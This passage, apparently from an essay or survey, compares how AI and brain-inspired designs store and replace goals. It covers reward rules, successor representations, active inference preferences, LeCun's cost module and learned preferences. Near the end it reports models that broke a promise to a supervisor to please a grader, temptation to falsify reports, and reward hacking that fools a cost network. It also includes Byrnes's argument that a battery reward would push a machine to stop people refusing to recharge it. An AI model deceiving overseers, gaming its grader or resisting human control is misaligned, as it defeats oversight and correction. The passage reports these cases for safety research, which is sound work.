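This falls below a tenth on the 22nd visit. The hall's value takes longer to fall because it depends on the kitchen's. If the robot keeps going from the hall to the kitchen and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the hall still has a third of its original value after 22 trips and falls below a tenth after 38.

Meanwhile the robot has to find the charger by chance. If it visited the kitchen and the study equally often, the study's value would overtake the kitchen's after seven visits to each. But the actor has learned to turn towards the kitchen, so the robot will visit the study less often at first.

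*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains why a small change causes so much relearning. Moving a reward changes one fact about the house, so a world model usually needs only one correction. But a stored value summarises everything that might happen later, so the same change makes the values of many other places wrong.

The designers could set all the values and action tendencies to zero instead of waiting for them to fade. But the robot had no other record of how to get around, so it would have to relearn its routes from the beginning.

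### Replanning with a world model

A model-based robot stores the layout as separate facts, such as which door leads from the hall to the landing. Once charging earns a reward of 1, the robot can work backwards to calculate that the study is worth 1, the landing 0.9 and the hall 0.81, so it turns towards the landing on its first trip.

In practice, most planners can't follow every possible route to its end. Carvalho and colleagues note that search works very well in games like Go and chess, especially when learned values guide it towards promising moves. If our robot looked only one room ahead and relied on its old critic for the rest, it would still prefer the kitchen and go the wrong way, even though its reward rule and world model were both correct.

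The robot can update its critic without moving. Russek and colleagues describe Dyna, a design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that trains the critic on events simulated by the world model or replayed from memory. 22 imagined visits to the kitchen could replace 22 real ones. If the robot replays old memories, the designers must first recalculate the rewards in them, or the robot will keep learning that water is good.

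Rats seem to choose both flexibly and by habit. Researchers test for habits by making a food less attractive and checking whether a rat still works for it. According to Russek and colleagues, rats with damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum fail to adjust their behaviour. Rats with damage to the outer part do adjust, even after enough training to normally form a habit. A machine that copied both systems might change its plans at once when its goal changed, and its habits later.

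Byrnes's model of the brain implies a similar delay. If someone replaced the innate circuits, the Thought Assessors would still predict a high valence for fetching water. Those predictions would change only after the new circuits had overridden them often enough.

### The successor representation

The successor representation is a compromise between storing values and storing a full world model. For each place, the robot stores how often it expects to visit every other place afterwards, and counts later visits for less:

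$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{1}[s_k = s'] \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[s_k = s']$ is 1 if the robot is at $s'$ after $k$ steps and 0 otherwise. The robot can learn $M$ from prediction errors, much as a critic learns values, except that the errors concern places instead of rewards. To find the value of a place, it multiplies the expected visits by the rewards $r$ and adds up the results:

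$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s')$$

The rewards are kept in a separate list. If the designers change that list, the robot can immediately recalculate every value, a step *Reward Bases* calls trivial once $M$ is stored. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style survey, says the method combines the speed of a model-free learner with some of the flexibility of a model-based one.

However, the expected visits depend on how the robot used to behave. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that a new reward also changes the best way to behave, which the successor representation alone can't easily determine. Suppose the designers leave a small reward of 0.1 for water and add a reward of 1 for charging. During its training, the robot went from the landing to the study only 2% of the time and otherwise entered the bedroom. Each trip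 ends in the kitchen, the bedroom or the study. The robot in the hall then compares the kitchen with the landing:

| What the robot stored | Value of kitchen | Value of landing | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits from fetching water | 0.1 | 0.018 | Kitchen |
| Expected visits from random exploration | 0.1 | 0.45 | Landing |
| Full world model | 0.1 | 0.9 | Landing |

In the top row, the robot undervalues the landing because it expects to enter the bedroom from there, as it did before. It has the right reward for the charger but multiplies it by a number close to zero. Random exploration avoids this problem because the robot enters each room equally often.

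Even a robot that had explored at random would have trouble with a locked door. The successor representation combines many individual steps into long-run totals, so a robot that finds the study locked can't immediately correct every total that depended on entering it. A robot with a full world model would only have to change one fact, that the study can be entered.

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested whether people store knowledge in this way. They had 520 people look for rewards in a virtual apartment or bar. Participants first learned the best route from the start. They then began several trials partway along and discovered that a reward or a connection had changed. Finally, they returned to the start and chose a route without feedback.

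In the apartment, 130 low-risk drinkers adapted well to new rewards, even in places they had rarely visited, but hardly at all to changed connections. A successor representation based on their usual routes should have failed for the rarely visited places, and a standard model-based learner should have adapted to the changed connections. Musial and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a successor representation based on random exploration, combined with some model-free learning. They can't rule out a model-based learner that updates rewards faster than connections. In the bar, both low-risk and high-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free learning, so how quickly people adapt to a new reward may depend on where they are.

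The experiment changed where people could find money or drinks, but not how much they wanted them. It therefore tests whether people use new information about rewards to update their existing plans, which is only part of replacing a goal. Changing what a person wants would be closer to giving the robot a new reward rule.

### Overwriting preferences in active inference

In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, Rangarajan and Rao (2026) ran a version of the robot test on artificial agents. They repeatedly moved the goal between rooms in a simulated four-room building. Two active inference agents with successor representations headed for each new goal immediately, while a model-free learner that stored a value for every action had to unlearn its old values each time.

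The active inference agents did well because they stored their predictions separately from their goals, and a reinforcement learner could do the same. Rangarajan and Rao note that when an agent can see exactly where it is, as in this test, its expected free energy reduces to expected reward. Their agents also learned from random exploration, which avoided the problem with the landing.

In these agents, $C$ is one of several arrays of numbers. Two others, $A$ and $B$, describe the world. $A$ specifies what the agent would observe in each state, and $B$ specifies where each action leads. The designers of our robot could therefore change $C$ without changing $A$ or $B$.

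Suppose $C$ gives a probability of 0.98 to ending a trip at the tap and 0.01 each to ending it at the charger or the bed. If the robot is certain where each plan leads, $G$ is 0.02 for going to the kitchen and 4.61 for going to the study. If the designers swap these probabilities for the tap and the charger, the two scores swap as well. With a confidence of 1, a robot choosing between these two plans would then go to the study 99% of the time.

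This works only if $C$ has an entry for the charger. Designers can list every outcome in a small simulation, but in a robot that sees through a camera, the charger may be a learned concept that they would first have to find.

The agent may also have habits. Rangarajan and Rao describe another array, $E$, which gives plans a probability before the agent has considered their outcomes, perhaps based on what it did in the past. They made all plans equally probable in their own experiments. When habits are included, the probability of a plan is proportional to

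$$E(\pi)\,e^{-G(\pi)}$$

If fetching water has left our robot with an $E$ of 0.99 for the kitchen and 0.01 for the study, it will still go to the kitchen about half the time after the change to $C$. The designers could solve this by resetting $E$ too.

Expected free energy also depends on uncertainty, so the agent can seek or avoid things that $C$ doesn't specify. In one of Rangarajan and Rao's simulations, the shortest path to the goal passed through a room where observations were unreliable. When they were unreliable enough, the agent took a longer path. If the landing were dark and our robot had another route to the charger, the robot might likewise avoid the landing, and no entry in $C$ would explain the detour.

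Another active inference agent responded to uncertainty in the opposite way. In *Successor Representation Active Inference*, Millidge and Buckley (2022) made some squares of a grid "unknowable", so that an agent standing on one could get the observation for any square in the same row. The agent valued these squares more highly because it treated them as a chance to gain information. It could recalculate its values without changing its successor representation, and the designers could adjust how much information counted relative to reward. An engineer therefore has to read the formula for $G$ as well as the list of preferences to know what an agent will pursue.

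### When there is no separate list

Some versions of active inference store preferences among the beliefs that the agent uses to interpret its senses. In one such account, an agent raises its arm by predicting that the arm is already up. Van de Cruys and colleagues similarly propose that the brain persistently expects normal blood sugar. In a hierarchy of predictions, a goal might be a high-level expectation that shapes what the lower levels expect to see and feel.

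Changing a goal stored this way would also change what the robot perceives, just as the lizard's desire for warmth could make it believe it was warm. If the designers replaced "I am fetching water" with "I am going to charge", the robot would be more likely to interpret a dark image as the study.

The lower levels may contain traces of the old goal as well. After hundreds of trips for water, the model may have learned that being in the hall is usually followed by being in the kitchen. That is partly a fact about the house and partly a result of the robot's old goal. Unless the model records which action the robot took, the designers can't change one part without the other.

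A hierarchy doesn't have to mix goals with beliefs in this way. Rangarajan and Rao's agent has one level for individual squares and another for whole rooms, but it scores a room by adding up the scores of its squares. The squares' scores depend on $C$, so a change to $C$ affects both levels. The agent also stores routes from each room to the doorways of neighbouring rooms. These routes remain useful after the goal moves because they lead to doorways, not to the old goal.

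In other agents, a neural network has learned to do the planning, so there is no list to replace at the moment of choice. Such networks are trained to make planning faster. Millidge and Buckley's standard active inference agent planned only seven steps ahead to keep computing time manageable, and it failed on larger grids. They describe "deep" active inference agents that use faster approximations instead of scoring every plan, and cite earlier work showing that such agents can run actor-critic algorithms.

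Suppose our robot used a network of this kind to choose its actions. The designers might still have the file of preferences they used in training, but editing it wouldn't change the trained network. They would have to retrain the network, though they could keep the world model and use it to simulate the practice. If they had instead trained the network to take the goal as an input, they could change the goal immediately, but the network might not handle goals very different from those it was trained on.

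### Sending a Thousand Brains system somewhere else

Changing the goal looks easiest in a Thousand Brains system, because a goal state is a message. The designers could send the robot a goal state located at the charger without changing its models of the house.

Nobody can run the full test on the version of Monty described earlier, because it chooses where to put a sensor to identify an object. To send it to a charger, developers would have to write something to produce that goal state. The white paper's "innate requirement" could do this, for example by responding to a low battery. The goal specification would then be that requirement rather than the message. If developers changed only the message, the requirement might send the robot back for water on the next trip.

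The goal also has to be divided into steps. According to one reply in the forum discussion *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, the developers don't expect any single part of the brain to handle all planning with models. As in the coffee example, different modules would handle different steps. If the modules work out these steps afresh each time, a new top-level goal should change all the steps.

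But the system may not always plan its steps anew. *The Thousand Brains Project* predicts that actions planned with models will become model-free after enough repetition. A robot that had fetched water hundreds of times might then have a stored routine for turning towards the kitchen, like the habits in $E$. An engineer could read the goal states and look through the modules' models of objects, which are graphs of points in space. Finding every stored routine could be harder, because no single part of the system would contain them all.

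### How separable each design is

How far a goal can be separated from the world model depends on the implementation at least as much as on the theory. In this respect, an active inference agent with its own $C$ is more like a model-based reinforcement learner than like an active inference agent that plans with a trained network. Making an agent faster often makes its goal harder to separate, because an agent can act quickly by storing the results of earlier planning, and those results may depend on the old goal.

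| Design | What designers can replace | What the system must relearn | What an engineer could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free actor-critic | The reward rule | Values and action tendencies | The reward rule and, in a small system, the values |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The reward rule | Old values and habits, perhaps through simulated practice | The reward rule and the predicted result of each plan |
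| Successor representation | The list of rewards | Expected visits, if old behaviour rarely led to the new goal | The rewards and expected visits |
| Active inference with a separate $C$ | $C$, and $E$ if there are habits | Often nothing | $C$, $E$ and the score of each plan |
| Active inference with preferences among its beliefs | A high-level expectation, which also affects perception | Predictions shaped by the old goal | The expectations, but not which are desires |
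| Active inference with a trained planning network | The preferences used in training | The planning network | The training preferences, but not easily the goal in the network |
| Thousand Brains system | The goal state and whatever produces it | Any stored routines | Goal states and models of objects |

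## Would engineers write the goals, or would the machine acquire them?

The designers of the household robot could replace its goal because they had written the first one. Byrnes expects the designers of brain-like AGI to write goals too. However, researchers have built active inference agents that form their own preferences or learn them from examples. Even when engineers write a reward, the system they train may come to pursue something else.

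### Which drives would programmers write?

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the drives that a brain-like AGI might have into three kinds.

| Kind of drive | Byrnes's examples | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Programmers will include them |
| Other human drives | Altruism, guilt, disgust, hunger | Programmers will leave them out unless someone works out how they operate and persuades developers to add them |
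| Drives that no animal has | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Programmers will include whichever ones suit their purposes |

The argument for building in curiosity applies to the start of training, when the machine has not yet learned that looking for new information is useful. An experienced machine that wanted to invent a solar cell would look for new information because this had worked before, so its designers could probably remove the innate drive by then. Curiosity alone might not lead a new machine to anything useful, since it could keep finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. Byrnes therefore expects designers to add a drive to attend to human language and other human activities. He thinks the language part would be easy, because it needs only software that can tell whether a sound is speech. But such software is normally a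 trained neural network, so even this simple drive would contain a rule that nobody wrote by hand.

Byrnes argues that general intelligence does not require social instincts, because people with very different instincts are all intelligent. High-functioning sociopaths can learn science, make elaborate plans and correctly explain what honour requires, but they do not want to act honourably. A patient known as SM, who has no amygdala, more or less lacks negative social emotions. These cases suggest that intelligence does not depend on any one set of social instincts. They are weaker evidence that it needs none, because Byrnes accepts that sociopaths have some, and all these people grew up among others who taught them.

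Byrnes thinks a drive to raise a bank balance would work well at first, then fail catastrophically once the machine could borrow money or hack the bank's website. He expects researchers to use such drives anyway because they are easy to code and produce impressive results early. This forecast assumes researchers will keep working as they do now, and it applies best to goals that code can measure. A drive to do whatever a supervisor wants also doesn't exist in nature, but Byrnes writes that nobody knows how to implement it.

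### LeCun's fixed cost module

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar proposal in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a sketch of an AI inspired by the brain. Unlike Hawkins, who treats motives as optional, LeCun made them a standard part of the design.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that calculates a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage. Engineers fix this part in advance, and training cannot alter it. The other part, a critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent tries to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run. Discomfort is reward with the sign reversed, so this is close to the actor-critic scheme, with a fixed, hand-written reward function.

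LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could rise when its battery runs low or its surroundings get dangerously hot, and fall when it stands up, explores or sees that people nearby are happy. He wants the module that computes this cost to be unchangeable so that the robot's behaviour cannot drift. Byrnes quotes these passages in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and objects that LeCun never explains how to calculate the social terms.

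Byrnes tries to fill the gap himself. Engineers could record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight on pain. The engineers would then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

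Suppose, for simplicity, that we add the first four ratings and subtract the fifth. A family dinner might score 10 + 7 + 10 + 2 − 1 = 28. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin until, in their delirium, they thank it again and again. That could score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how the network and the critic would rate this plan, since neither was trained on anything like it, though he doesn't say the robot would necessarily carry it out. The robot's search for plans with a low predicted cost also tends to find the cases that the network or the critic gets wrong. For example, the robot might learn to edit films with strange textures that the network mistakes for human joy.

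In this version, engineers write the questions and the weights, but the network learns how to turn an image into a rating. LeCun's module could therefore stay fixed even though nobody wrote its most important rule.

Keeping the rule fixed may not keep the goal fixed either. The module receives other parts of the system's representation of the current or predicted world, and those parts keep learning. A battery sensor's reading means the same thing throughout training, but a pattern of activity that stands for a smile early on might stand for something else later. Byrnes has asked how an unchanging module could cope with this. The mouse's escape reflex avoids the problem because it does not depend on learned concepts.

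Byrnes also thinks some of the easier terms would make a machine harder to control. If the reward function penalizes low battery charge, the machine has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. A curiosity term creates a similar problem, because people might not give the machine anything new to study. Designers could leave out the battery term, but on Byrnes's own account they may need the curiosity term.

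### Sennesh's objections to the label

LeCun's agent calculates its own cost, whereas reinforcement learning programmers often treat reward as coming from outside the agent. The neuroscientist Eli Sennesh dislikes calling the brain a reinforcement learner partly for this reason. Byrnes summarised two of his objections after they argued about it, though Sennesh did not necessarily endorse the summary. First, the label implies that reward is in the environment, when the brain would have to calculate it from internal signals. Second, it implies that the brain maximises a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for exponentially less.

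Byrnes answers that if a brain-like algorithm appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, everyone in AI would call it reinforcement learning. He adds that psychologists used the term before computer scientists did, for learning in which actions with satisfying results become more likely, a principle Edward Thorndike called the law of effect. He accepts that the brain is not a reinforcement learner if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers now publish under that name. When talking with Sennesh, he would instead call the relevant part of the brain its "Bellman-solving system", after the Bellman equation, the standard equation for a value function.

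They disagree more about terminology than about how the brain works. Byrnes also places reward in internal circuits, and his example of the stubbed toe showed that he doubts the brain adds up rewards in the textbook way. But the first objection matters for machines. A programmer who builds a chess program can take the reward from the result of the game, while someone who copies the brain also has to design the internal calculation, as Keramati and Gutkin did with their set points. Byrnes's remark about GitHub is a prediction about engineers, so it supports his forecast that they would look for a reward function to fill in, but it isn't evidence that the brain has one.

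### Agents that learn to prefer what they have seen

The forecast would be wrong if useful machines could develop goals that nobody wrote. Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning in a grid game, and they let some of their agents learn their own preferences. The game takes place on a frozen lake of nine squares. One square contains a Frisbee and another contains a hole, and an agent that enters either cannot leave. The agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative at the hole and neutral elsewhere.

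In the ordinary version, the researchers wrote the prior preference $C$ themselves, with a utility of 4 for a positive score and −4 for a negative one. In the other version, the agent started with no preference between scores and kept a count of what it observed. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, state the rule for updating the counts:

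$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \alpha r_i \qquad\qquad C_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here $c_i$ is the count for outcome $i$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The term $r_i$ is 1 if the agent has just observed outcome $i$ and 0 otherwise, so it is not a reward, despite the letter. The second equation turns the counts into average preferences.

Suppose each of the three scores starts with a count of 1 and the agent falls into the hole in five episodes. For simplicity, let $\alpha = 1$ and count only the last observation of each episode. The counts are now 6 for a negative score and 1 for each of the others, so $C$ gives the negative score a probability of 0.75 and the positive score 0.125. In reward terms, the hole is worth about 1.8 ($\ln 6$) more than the Frisbee, because the rule doesn't treat negative scores as bad.

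Simulated agents that kept falling into the hole came to seek it, and those that kept reaching the Frisbee came to seek the Frisbee. When agents learned about the lake and their preferences at the same time, they explored at first but went straight to the hole after five trials. Sajid and colleagues count this as success because, by their definition, an active inference agent only has to develop a consistent way of behaving and keep to it.

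An animal that learned all its preferences this way would lack the stubborn innate expectations that Van de Cruys and colleagues describe. A lizard, for example, might learn to seek the cold.

#### Agents that faced the wall

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested the rule, which they called Pepper, in larger environments. They first trained a world model by having the agent explore places where several learned predictors disagreed. Then they froze the model and updated only the preferences, at the end of each episode.

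One environment was a frozen lake of 256 squares with no reward. Some agents learned preferences about states of the world. They settled in a small part of the map when it stayed the same, explored most when it changed at a moderate rate, and went straight to one of two favourite locations when it changed at every step. Other agents learned preferences about types of tile and tended to prefer neutral tiles, which covered most of the map.

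The second environment was a three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls. The agents came to strongly prefer looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. This closely resembles the dark room problem, but Friston's reply does not apply, because these agents began with no innate expectations and learned under the rule to prefer what they saw most often.

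#### What the designers still decided

No one wrote a preference for holes or grey walls, so this is an exception to Byrnes's forecast. But the designers still influenced the result. They built the room and decided which outcomes the agent could tell apart, whether its preferences would concern tiles or states, how fast the counts would grow, and that every outcome would start equal. A designer could probably make an agent seek the Frisbee without writing any preference, just by starting it next to the Frisbee often enough.

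The experiment also shows that preferences a machine acquires itself can still be separate from its world model. The agents learned their own preferences but stored them as a list of counts beside a frozen world model, so engineers could have overwritten the list at any time. When the researchers removed accumulated counts, the agents explored consistently.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that designers who use this method give up control over what the agent does. They advise against it for self-driving cars, unless people supervise the agent while it forms its preferences. Companies usually build machines for particular tasks, so they have little reason to let a machine's goals depend on its early experience.

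### Preferences learned from experts

Demonstrations give designers more control. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert performances of a task. The network learned which observation tends to come next when an expert is in control, and the researchers used its predictions as the agent's prior preference. They then converted the preference into a reward:

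$$R_t = \ln \tilde{p}(o_{t+1}\mid o_t) + \text{information value}$$

Here $\tilde{p}(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)$ is the probability that an expert who observed $o_t$ would observe $o_{t+1}$ next. The first term converts preference to reward as described earlier, except that the preference now depends on the agent's current situation.

This helps in a task called MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley to reach a flag. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up, so the car has to back away from the flag first to build up speed. A hand-written preference for being near the flag would discourage this first move. If experts at the bottom of the valley back away 80% of the time, the learned preference gives backing away a reward of ln 0.8, or −0.22, and driving towards the flag a reward of ln 0.2, or −1.61.

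In the experiments, agents with a hand-written preference learned little in MountainCar and learned to balance a pole on a cart more slowly than the other agents. The researchers did not test a hand-written preference in a third task, swinging a jointed arm, because it was unclear what preference they should write. Engineers may therefore have good practical reasons not to write a goal directly, even for a simple task.

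The goal still came from reward functions that people wrote. The expert performances came from a public collection of programs that had used those functions to learn the tasks by reinforcement learning. If the experts had been human drivers, their aims would have come from human drives and upbringing. In either case, the designers choose whom to copy and what to record.

It is also unclear how much the learned preference helped beyond imitation. A program that just copied the experts' actions did about as well in MountainCar and better at balancing the pole. Shin and colleagues tested only simple tasks and found the learning process unstable.

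### AXIOM takes its goal from the game

One might expect a more capable active inference system to rely less on rewards. *AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns simple video games from the picture on the screen. It divides the picture into objects and learns how they move and what happens when they meet. After 10,000 steps, it had scored higher on average than two strong reinforcement learning systems in six of ten games. In Hunt, for example, it scored 206 and the others scored 4 and 6.

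But AXIOM gets its goal from the game's own score, much like the larger active inference programs that Torresan and colleagues describe. It receives a reward along with the picture at each step, and its world model learns which events bring rewards or penalties. For example, there is a penalty when a ball hits the bottom of the screen. AXIOM chooses a plan by adding up the value of the rewards and information it expects to gain. The researchers created the games with help from a large language model, so AI may have drafted some of the scoring rules, but AXIOM did not choose them.

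The results also bear on Byrnes's claim that a learner needs curiosity. AXIOM's average score was higher without the information term in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The term sometimes led AXIOM to places that were informative but lowered its score. The term did help in the game Bounce, where the average was 27 with it and 8 without it. Shin and colleagues also found that their information term made little difference. These games are short and simple, and a machine that had to learn about the whole world might still need curiosity.

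### Writing a reward does not settle what the system pursues

Today's language models are not brain-like in Byrnes's sense, but their developers combine several ways of specifying goals. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores its answers. The grader may be a neural network that has learned to judge answers, or a set of tests for the code the model writes. Developers also write principles in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's rule that company policies take priority over users' requests, and train models to follow them. People write the tests and the principles, but a learned grader applies rules that no one wrote, and the effect of a written principle depends on how the model interprets it.

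Whoever writes the reward, the system may learn to pursue something that is only correlated with it. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The difference became visible only when the coin was placed somewhere else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in language models. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to please the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

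To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another version on documents that reversed these preferences. The documents had to set the grader against the leadership because a model that wanted to please the leadership might otherwise have assumed that both had the same preferences.

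In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early model's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. The late model also reacted much more strongly than the early one in a second test that tempted them to falsify a report. In tests of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, later models sided more with the grader on average, but the trend was weak or mixed in some types of task.

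The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom the model was trained to please, but it often failed for the one trained to please users. The invented documents may also have had a side effect. Both versions of the early model broke the promise much less often than the same model had before reading any documents, perhaps because so many of them discussed honesty.

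Højmark and colleagues think that more training on rewards strengthens this tendency, because working out what the grader will reward works in almost any task. Better training examples might not remove it. Engineers can penalise an agent that runs right when the coin is on the left, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets a high score every time.

This is indirect evidence about brain-like AGI, because a language model has been trained on text about graders before anyone rewards it, while a learner that starts blank would have to learn that its rewards come from a particular mechanism. But the same gap could arise under Byrnes's theory. In his sweater example, what the person comes to want depends on which ideas were active when they felt the warmth. In a machine that understood its own design, one of those ideas could be the reward signal. Programmers who wrote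 the whole reward function would still need experiments to find out what the machine had learned to want.
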